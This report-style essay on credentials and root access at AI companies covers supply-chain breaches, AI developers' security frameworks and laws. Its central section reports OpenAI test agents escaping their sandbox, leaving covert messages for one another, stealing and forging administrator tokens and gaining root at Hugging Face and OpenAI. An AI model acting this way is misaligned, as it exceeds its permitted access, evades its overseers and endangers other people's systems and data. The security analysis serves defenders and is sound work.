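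On paper, two people had approved the release. But the owner's token gave the attacker the other two within minutes, so the second approval added almost no protection. The compromises were therefore not independent, although the simple probability model assumes they are. The office laptop would have been a better obstacle, though perhaps not a sufficient one. An attacker with an owner's rights might have been able to change the approval rule, but that would have been one more conspicuous step.

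The malicious LiteLLM release was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and for longer in the registries that supply Docker images. It was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Wiz figures in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, but automated systems make many downloads, so the number of victims is probably smaller. The code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if nobody opened LiteLLM, and searched for stored keys to AI services. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach.

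An outside researcher raised the alarm 27 minutes after the release of the malicious version. The attacker controlled LiteLLM's own pipeline, which built and signed that version. The signature did not reveal the tampering because it shows only which pipeline produced a file.

The team could have prevented all of this by cancelling one key in May. They had already decided to cancel it, and doing so would have taken a few minutes.

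### A sign-in at Vercel

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed a break-in that started at Context.ai, a small AI company. A Vercel employee had signed in to a Context.ai tool with a work Google account and had given the tool broad access to that account. Attackers who had compromised Context.ai used this access to take over the account.

From there the intruders reached some of Vercel's internal systems and read settings that customers had stored. Such settings often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel stored settings that customers had marked as sensitive in a form that nobody could read back, and it said it had no evidence that the intruders had obtained any of those. Customers who had not marked their settings as sensitive had to replace their credentials.

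A hardware security key would not have helped, because Context.ai's systems held a token that worked without the employee signing in. The most useful control would have been to require an administrator to approve any outside tool, and the permissions it requests, before staff could connect it to a work account. Google's business accounts offer this setting. Treating every stored setting as sensitive unless the customer chose otherwise would have limited the damage.

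### Which cases involved root

| Case | First access | Root or something close to it | Control most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Permission to read documents | None reported | A full search of his uploads at the first warning |
| ByteDance intern | An intern's cluster account | Unclear | Limits on stopping or changing other people's work |
| Beijing deletion | A login that should have ended | Root over another department's files | Closing old accounts |
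| Grok's instructions | Ability to edit the prompt | None reported | Review that the server enforces |
| Microsoft's link | A public token | Full control of one storage account | A narrow token with a short life |
| xAI key | A public API key | None | Automatic cancellation |
| LiteLLM, March | Stolen Trivy credentials | Possible through the victims' stolen keys | Fixed versions and a scanner without secrets |
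| LiteLLM, October | An uncancelled master key | Owner's rights over all the company's code | Cancelling the key |
| Vercel | A token held by an outside AI tool | Entry to some internal systems | Approval of outside tools |

Only Wang in Beijing clearly used root in the ordinary sense. The October attacker had something comparable, because an owner of the code can change what thousands of other companies run. He moved from a key for an experimental system to an owner's token and then to the release pipeline. Some of the Kubernetes tokens and SSH keys stolen from victims in the March attack may well have led to root, but nobody has published a count.

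A company that guards only its list of root users would have missed most of these cases, because the harm came from permissions that sounded minor, such as editing a prompt, running a scanner or letting an agent propose code. For each token, a security team needs to know what else its holder could obtain with it, and what further access that would give.

None of the public accounts describes anyone defeating a hardware security key. Either the person already had legitimate access or the attacker used a token that did not require a key. The keys are still worth having, since they presumably stopped other attacks. But in at least four of the nine cases (Beijing, Microsoft, xAI's key and LiteLLM in October), somebody had left a credential active long after it should have been cancelled. Cancelling those credentials would have cost much less than buying new equipment.

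### What public cases leave out

These cases became public because they were hard to hide. Millions of people saw Grok's strange replies, the Beijing company could not train its models, and LiteLLM had to warn its users to protect themselves. An administrator who copies a model's weights is harder to notice, because the original stays in place and the service keeps running. If the company does find out, it may dismiss the person without telling anyone. So although none of the nine cases involves a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, that is weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

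The record also contains little evidence about which controls work. If the office laptop had blocked a malicious release in September, LiteLLM might never have reported it. Cloudflare was unusual in publishing an account of the failed phishing attack against it in 2022. The cases also don't show how many companies had the same weakness but weren't harmed, so they can't establish the annual risk per person for the probability model.

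A company's first explanation of an incident can be wrong, even in a careful notice. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), published the day after the October attack, reported that LiteLLM initially suspected the tokens had come from the logs of a server exposed to the internet. On 23 October, the company corrected this and traced the attack to the master key. A customer who acted only on the first explanation might have cleaned up her logs but left her old keys working. xAI, by contrast, has given only one explanation of the May change, and ByteDance's account differs from both Tian's and the anonymous colleagues'.

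The missing control also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. LiteLLM's staff relaxed the laptop rule because customers were waiting for fixes, and most companies that relax a rule for a week suffer no harm. Staff who run a training cluster face the same pressure when it is losing money every hour it sits idle. A security team could plan for this by deciding in advance which rules staff may relax in a hurry, and by setting an end date on every exception so that the old rule returns automatically.

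## The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents gained root access

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents gained root on machines at both companies without a person directing the individual steps. This is the best-documented case of AI systems acquiring privileged credentials, because both companies published long accounts and outside researchers examined some of the evidence.

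The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage. Outside investigators found that 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and that 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

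### One credential for many agents

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to control their access to the internet. They still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package server and gave many research workloads the same credential for it. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this a "reader" credential, but agents could also use it to leave files on the server. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave notes for one another, which did not require a software flaw. In the first note, an agent asked for a file that was missing from its task.

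Agents were already using strangers' credentials. On 13 May, one used a Hugging Face user's publicly leaked token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, others found six more leaked tokens and used them to write to Hugging Face. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in how the package server renewed tokens to get an administrator's token. Within 22 minutes they had also created two administrator accounts, so cancelling the token alone would no longer have removed their access.

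The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their heavy use made the server unavailable late on 4 July.

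Responders then found the unauthorised account, and on 5 July they took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. An alert for every new administrator account might have let them act much sooner. A network scan can look like part of a hacking test, but there is no good reason to create an administrator account during one.

OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flawed function. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were reaching the internet through the rebuilt server and leaving messages in folder names. On 9 July, the server issued access tokens valid for a year to agents that had not identified themselves. NIST's draft guidance recommends a one-hour limit for access tokens. The tokens did not make the agents administrators, and their attempts to gain administrator access failed at first.

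### From exposed tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts could write to the site, then posted the credentials on the message board for other agents to use.

These user credentials let the agents upload datasets to Hugging Face but did not give them access to its internal systems. Hugging Face's servers processed the uploaded datasets, and flaws in that processing let the agents read the secrets stored on a worker, one of the machines that handle datasets, and later run their own commands there. The agents got the first worker's secrets at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and production credentials were on the message board by 05:04.

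The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers and gained root on at least one node. With root they could read a cluster's stored secrets. One stored object contained 136 keys, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) quotes at length. Hugging Face traced everything the agents did over the rest of that day and the next to their reading that object.

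Two of those keys were especially useful. One could be used to register new devices on Hugging Face's private network, and the agents used it 181 times. The other belonged to a connector, a service that manages access to Kubernetes clusters. An agent could use this key to list about 54 clusters.

The two companies describe the power of this second key differently. OpenAI says it gave "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access", which is confusing because administrators can normally make changes. According to Delinea, Hugging Face had given one connector credential to many clusters and placed it in system:masters, the group that bypasses all permission checks. The agents had full control of two clusters within a second, and reached most of the others that accepted the credential. Hugging Face probably knows better than OpenAI what its own credential could do. OpenAI also reports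 that agents started a privileged job in one connected cluster and a job in another, which read-only access would not allow.

The agents did much less harm than this access allowed. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. But the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test, according to the Hugging Face summary in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Every destructive cloud command they sent was a dry run, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

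The agents also took one of Hugging Face's signing keys and used it to forge tokens. Delinea reports that investigators saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. But OpenAI says an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. OpenAI's account is probably more complete on this point, because it came out a month after Hugging Face's and makes OpenAI's own agents look worse.

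### The signing key that worked twice

On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run code on OpenAI's package server. They stole the key the server used to sign tokens and made themselves an administrator token.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had replaced the affected credentials but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

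On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found the stolen signing key and code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left both in a part of the package server that agents could read without logging in. The server still accepted the key, so the new agents could make a new administrator token without stealing the key again. OpenAI notes that agents that can make new credentials on demand don't need to keep a hidden program running on the server.

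OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions at 12:03 UTC that day. OpenAI's timeline then records the following.

- At 14:43, agents used tokens stolen from a build pipeline to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud. These included the package server's master keys and credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.
- At 15:59, agents gained root on a node by using a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. They also obtained cluster-admin, the top role in Kubernetes.
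- At 17:37, responders began stopping the test runs, about five and a half hours after the alert.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also shut down six jobs and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used as message boards.

Matching credentials helped reveal who had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI publicly said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

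### Which steps depended on software flaws

Better management of credentials would have stopped some of these steps, but others depended on flaws that no credential policy could have removed.

| Step | Did the agents need a software flaw? | Credential measure that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging notes in May | No | A credential that could only read |
| Becoming package server administrator in June | Yes, previously unknown | None against the flaw; an alert on new administrators would have shown its use |
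| Using 14 people's Hugging Face accounts | No | Cancelling leaked tokens |
| Entering Hugging Face's workers | Yes, in dataset processing | None against the flaw; fewer secrets on each worker |
| Controlling many Hugging Face clusters | No further flaw for this step | A separate, limited credential for each cluster |
| Stealing the package server's signing key | Yes, previously unknown | Keeping the key in a hardware security module |
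| Making an administrator token on 19 July | No | Replacing the stolen key |
| Gaining root on an OpenAI node | Yes, publicly known | None; OpenAI needed to update the software |

Delinea, which sells access-management software, argues that the agents never had to defeat an authentication control at Hugging Face. That seems broadly right for this half of the attack, because once inside, the agents mostly used keys that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. Delinea overstates its case, however, when it divides the attack into twelve steps and says ten were "reads" of credentials. Its own chart labels only four steps as reads and one as running code.

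This explanation fits OpenAI's half of the incident less well, because previously unknown flaws twice turned limited access into administrator access. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, instead blames the design, in which OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach one shared server with network access. Designers of a sandbox for a model trained to find flaws should assume that the model will find one. Removing the connection would have protected OpenAI against flaws it did not yet know about, which a new credential policy could not do.

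Others think the models' behaviour is the harder problem. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. They may well be right, but the agents at Hugging Face did not need exceptional ability to use a connector credential that worked on every cluster.

### What separate and narrower credentials would have changed

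OpenAI gave one credential to many workloads, and the agents then shared the credentials they found with each other. Issuing a separate credential to each agent would solve only the first problem, because an agent can still post its own token on a message board. A token tied to a private key would be harder to pass on, but an agent with the key could send requests on behalf of the others.

When agents can communicate, a security team should assume that each may have the combined access of the whole group. One agent found the 14 tokens, and agents in later tests could use them without searching. Sharing discoveries also makes the probability of a breach hard to estimate from the number of agents, because 700 agents that do so are not making 700 independent attempts.

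Separate credentials would still have helped investigators. Research workloads shared the package-server credential, so a log entry could show that one of them had acted, but not which one. Hugging Face's connector credential caused the same problem because clusters that shared it looked alike in the records. If each workload had used its own identity, OpenAI could have cut off one agent in June without disrupting the rest. It would also have had a clearer reason to do so, because it could have seen one test account requesting administrator rights.

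Narrow permissions also worked in one small part of the incident. One GPT-5.6 agent got temporary credentials for a Hugging Face worker, which let it read information about that machine and its job, but Hugging Face's cluster denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets. Other agents got around this limit by issuing themselves tokens for a storage program, whose role Delinea describes as too broad.

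Storing the 136 keys in separate objects with separate permissions would also have helped, because the agents would have needed permission for each one. Root access on the right machines might still have exposed many of the keys, but a single read probably would not have exposed both the network key and the connector credential.

Short credential lifetimes would have limited the damage only partly. The agents posted the first production credentials within half an hour of obtaining them, and went from running code on one worker to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. They also stayed on the workers, where they could have collected new tokens as the old ones expired. A key that could register only one device would have helped more, by blocking most of the 181 registrations.

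Routine rotation would not have prevented the events of 19 July either. Agents reused the signing key six days after other agents had stolen it, and the shortest interval NIST's draft recommends for replacing such keys is 30 days. OpenAI needed to notice the theft and replace the key immediately. A hardware security module would at least have kept the agents from leaving a copy of the key for others.

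Software carried out every step, so none of them could have required a person to touch a hardware security key. OpenAI could require that touch before anyone creates an administrator account or raises an account's privileges. If the server enforces it, this requirement would stop an agent that has only a stolen administrator token, but not one that controls the server's software, as the agents did by 29 June.

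### OpenAI's changes and what it left out

OpenAI's plan deals mostly with isolation and monitoring. The company removed the package server from the research environment where the tests ran. It is restricting outgoing connections to an approved list and requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also adding more sensors, and decoys that trigger an alert when an agent touches them.

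OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system now calls someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, when responders correctly identified what the agents were doing but let them continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

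OpenAI also restricted access to the research model. By 23 July it had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down, and it had locked down the weights. On 29 July, nine days after linking its models to the attack, it found and shut down another version that it had missed. It then moved the saved copies to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

The plan contains little about credentials, although they were involved at almost every stage. OpenAI calls least privilege and strong authentication vital, but it does not commit to a separate identity for each agent, a maximum lifetime for tokens or a schedule for replacing signing keys. Its separate *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* does promise fewer standing privileges. OpenAI staff also discussed credentials at the Black Hat security conference in August and, according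 to the programmer Simon Willison, described how agents exploited service accounts with too many permissions.

OpenAI also did not say whether it had replaced all 956 secrets that the agents read. It started rebuilding the affected cluster and its storage, but a rebuild does not revoke secrets that give access to other systems. OpenAI did not say whether any of the secrets, or the cluster-admin role, would have given the agents access to model weights. Its statement that the incident did not affect customer data does not cover model weights. OpenAI may have good security reasons for withholding some of this, but it could confirm that it had replaced the secrets without revealing what they gave access to.

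### How far the evidence reaches

Outside evidence covers only part of the incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and three researchers spent six days at its offices without payment from the company. They concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. Their study did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned fixes. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, describes how security researchers separately searched public storage and recovered 510 of the agents' files, which cover less than nine hours.

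The account of the administrator access in June, the decision on 27 June and the root access on 19 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The admissions are embarrassing, which makes them more believable, but a company can report truthfully and still leave out things that outsiders would consider important.

The test conditions were also unusual. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents had far more time to reason than OpenAI's customers can give them. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. The incident therefore can't show how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way. The experiment is less reassuring about research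 clusters, where OpenAI says models often run without the safeguards it uses for customers.

The agents in the OpenAI incident chose their own targets, and better training might have prevented that. But even a well-behaved agent that a company already trusts is dangerous if a thief takes it over. Limiting what an agent can reach reduces the damage in either case.

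## What AI companies disclose and what rules require

Most of what outsiders know about root access at AI companies comes from the companies' own policies and the laws that require them. These documents are good evidence of what a company has promised, but not of what its staff do in practice, such as when a cluster fails at night. For example, xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's prompt, but somebody changed the prompt without review. Written promises are still useful because employees and journalists can compare them with what happens, and in some places a regulator can penalise a company that breaks them.

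### What developers publish about access to weights

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists encryption of the model weights, continuous monitoring, access controls, and inspections of the buildings that house the weights. OpenAI also screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors them for unusual activity.

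OpenAI's framework lists multi-factor login, multi-party approval and detailed logging only as examples of access controls, so it does not specify which actions need a second person. It limits direct access to "authorized personnel" without giving a maximum number of people. Under the framework, the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which a company could satisfy without logging anything. The framework does not mention hardware security keys, although OpenAI's staff use them, so the company's practice may well be stricter than the framework requires.

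OpenAI has been more specific about the login rules for its customers than for its employees. From 1 September 2026 it required outside users of its most advanced cybersecurity models to log in with a hardware key, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. The rule relies on an account setting that OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) had described in April as optional. OpenAI may hold employees to equally specific rules without publishing them, since customers have to know which device to buy, whereas a company can tell its employees privately.

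Some of the best-known details about security at OpenAI's offices come from press reports. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a July 2025 Financial Times report, which cited unnamed people close to the company and described stricter staff vetting and tighter control of sensitive information. The reported measures included fingerprint scans at some doors and a ban on internet connections without specific approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", under which only cleared employees could discuss a project such as the o1 model with each other. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and did not follow a specific incident. The reports don't show how many doors had scanners or whether those doors led to machines that held model weights.

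OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers the most serious risks. It sets thresholds called High and Critical for dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches High must have stronger security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, objected that the security standard was vague and did not name the attackers it should stop. It also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical threshold.

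That gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused many workloads involving Astra and promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", but did not describe them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would revise the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage of a model's use and sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges.

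Other developers' frameworks are mostly shorter on security, and they are difficult to compare because each defines its aim differently.

| Developer | Attackers it aims to stop | Published position on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Mainly non-state groups, and some insiders | Two people must authorise access |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | None named in its security section | Multi-party approval, as one example of a control |
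| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Depends on the RAND level that it assigns to each capability | Roughly SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, and higher for automating AI research |
| Meta (February 2025) | None named precisely | A small number of experts, for the most dangerous models |
| xAI (August 2025) | A "motivated non-state actor" | No detailed rule |

An advantage of Google DeepMind's approach is that anyone can look up what RAND recommends at each level. SL2, for instance, includes hardware security keys but does not cover insiders. But Google's framework uses the levels as a rough guide, so it does not commit the company to every measure RAND lists.

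None of the five seems to publish how many people can read its weights. No leading Chinese developer seems to have published a comparable account either. DeepSeek and several others release the weights of their main models, so theft of those models is not a concern. They still have to protect their unreleased models from theft and tampering.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 and the dispute over insiders

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), its own scale, which does not match RAND's. In May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, to a model for the first time. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include two-party authorization for access to weights, which Anthropic was still putting in place in 2023, and software that lets staff computers run only approved programs. In the accompanying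 report, Anthropic also describes limits on how fast data can leave and concedes that the first version "will almost certainly not be perfect".

The dispute is about which insiders these controls are supposed to stop. ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company updated on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the safeguards. The policy lists internal employees among the attackers it covers, but it commits Anthropic to addressing only "basic insider risk" and excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the passage at length.

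The policy defines a basic insider as someone who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process the weights. An employee who has such access, or who can request it, counts as a sophisticated insider regardless of technical skill. Anthropic therefore does not claim that ASL-3 would stop people with root access to those systems, although two-party authorization should still hinder them. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

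Anthropic's choice is defensible because protecting weights against people whose jobs require access to them is much harder than protecting them against everyone else, and a company that promised to do so might be unable to keep that promise. But the size of the excluded group is unknown, and it would include most engineers if most of them can request temporary access.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* focuses more on the cloud companies that run Claude in their data centres. Anthropic's policy covers "corporate espionage teams", but the paper argues that managers or technicians at a cloud company could physically access the servers, and that Anthropic can't be highly protected against them. One reply was that the policy excludes such people, as it does sophisticated insiders. This reading seems strained, because the policy's insider categories describe Anthropic's own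 employees.

The technical half of the critique is stronger now than when it was written, because attacks on server memory have become cheaper and now work on current machines. The rest depends on facts that outsiders don't have, such as who at the cloud companies may enter the machine rooms and which machines hold model weights. A cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk enormous legal and commercial damage, but that risk might not deter a single bribed technician.

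Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026 with a third version, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models. The 2025 text remains useful because few companies have defined so precisely which of their staff a security standard leaves out.

### The law in Europe, California and New York

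The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the act but has to show this in another way.

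The code goes into more detail about internal access than either of the American laws. A developer that signs must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. It must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and allow physical access only to people who need it. It must authorise each person and program that can reach the weights, enforce this with multi-factor login, and audit the list of those authorised at least every six months. The code also calls for confidential computing where appropriate. A developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim.

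The security section of OpenAI's framework has nearly the same headings as the code's security appendix, in the same order. This suggests that OpenAI wrote the section to match the code, so the resemblance is little evidence of what the company would have disclosed voluntarily. The framework is vaguer in places, such as promising "regular review" of access where the code sets a six-month interval for audits.

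The code requires developers to limit how many people have unrestricted access to the weights, but it does not cap the number of root holders or require a second person to approve unrestricted access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is not law, so a fine would be for breaching the act.

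California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

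These words clearly cover an administrator who copies or alters a model. But the law requires a company only to describe its practices and follow that description, and sets no minimum standard for them. So a developer that promised very little could comply more easily than one that promised two-person approval and sometimes skipped it. Developers can also redact details to protect their security if they keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

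Under SB 53, developers would have to report few thefts of model weights. A developer must report unauthorized access to weights or their removal if this results in death or bodily injury, so a thief who quietly copied a model and kept it would not trigger that duty. The EU code is stricter and requires an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public might never see it.

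New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

The first big case about an AI company's internal security relies on older law. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit singles it out. A court has yet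 to decide whether poor control of credentials and test environments can be a public nuisance.

### The NIST standards behind the promises

Both the EU code and OpenAI's framework mention multi-factor authentication, a term that covers methods of very different strength. A company could truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication even if its administrators logged in with a password and a text-message code, which a phisher can intercept.

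The current version of NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, dates from 2025 and defines three authenticator assurance levels (AALs).

- AAL1 accepts a single factor, such as a password.
- AAL2 requires two factors. The service must offer at least one method that resists phishing, but users may choose a weaker one, and text-message codes are still allowed with some restrictions.
- AAL3 requires two factors and a method that resists phishing, based on a private key that cannot leave its device. A hardware security key with a PIN can qualify, but a synced passkey can't.

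At AAL3 the user must also log in again at least every 12 hours, and NIST recommends ending a session after 15 minutes without activity. RAND's advice to require the key again for each sensitive action is much stricter.

The guidelines bind US federal agencies, not AI companies. Still, an AI company could promise that "all root access requires AAL3", which would be short and checkable and would give attackers no useful information. This promise wouldn't specify who should have root, because the AALs cover only the login. A separate scale in the same guidelines rates how carefully an organisation verifies a person's identity at enrolment, which matters more against impostors who get themselves hired.

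NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls, including controls on who may do what. Many contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. The dual authorization control, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but leaves the organisation to decide which. Even the strictest of NIST's standard sets of controls omits dual authorization, so an organisation can follow that set in full without a two-person rule.

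An overlay is a selection from this catalogue, adapted for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including ones for single agents, groups of agents and companies that develop AI models. An overlay for developers could fill in the blank by naming the copying of weights as an action that needs two people. The draft SL5 standard, which is for the highest level of protection, already builds on the same catalogue. NIST's overlays would be voluntary for private companies, but regulators and customers could refer to them in rules and contracts more easily than to a phrase like "appropriate access controls".

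### Letting outside evaluators in

To check whether a company's claims are true, outside evaluators need access that the company is trying to restrict. The EU code requires signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out the risks of such access. The paper, written with Google funding for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws on three workshops and advice from 39 experts.

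Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and sometimes the ability to train it further. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything, including the weights and training data. An evaluator with only black-box access can try only a limited number of questions and may misjudge why the model answered as it did.

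Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of attack. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, and "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route. The ratings below cover the four risks most closely related to root access and credentials. A dash means they marked the combination as not applicable.

| Access given to the evaluator | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
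|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | – | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections around the model | – | – | – | High |
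| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The matrix is a useful checklist, but some ratings look wrong. It marks access to weights that outlasts a contract as not applicable, though an evaluator who can still read the weights months after her contract ends is surely a risk. It also marks stolen credentials as not applicable for tools and connections, although that kind of access includes authentication tokens and another table in the paper lists credential compromise among its risks. The medium rating for theft through computing infrastructure also seems low, because someone with full access to the machines can normally copy anything stored on them. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them.

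The paper acknowledges that its evidence for some of the risks is thin. Its example of access that outlasts its purpose is a folder that one of Anthropic's contractors left open to the public, which is a different mistake. A better example is the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could not withdraw access afterwards because it had sent out copies. The paper classes this as accidental exposure, although somebody presumably chose to post the file.

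Most of the recommended controls are ones a company should apply to its own engineers. They include hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, logged sessions and a working environment from which evaluators cannot export files. Hurel and colleagues also want developers to check an evaluator's own security before granting access, and both sides to look for dormant accounts. These accounts need particular attention because the company's personnel department, which normally tells administrators when to close an account, doesn't handle evaluators' departures.

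If each person who can copy the weights has an illustrative 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a company with 50 such people has a 39.5% chance of at least one compromise. Giving the same access to six people from an evaluator raises that to 43%. They add far less risk if they work on a server that limits output. Evaluators can do much of their work on such a server, as long as it lets them run their own tests.

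The terms of such visits became a public dispute in late 2026. After Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four may see saved models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the task. OpenAI said the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

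In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

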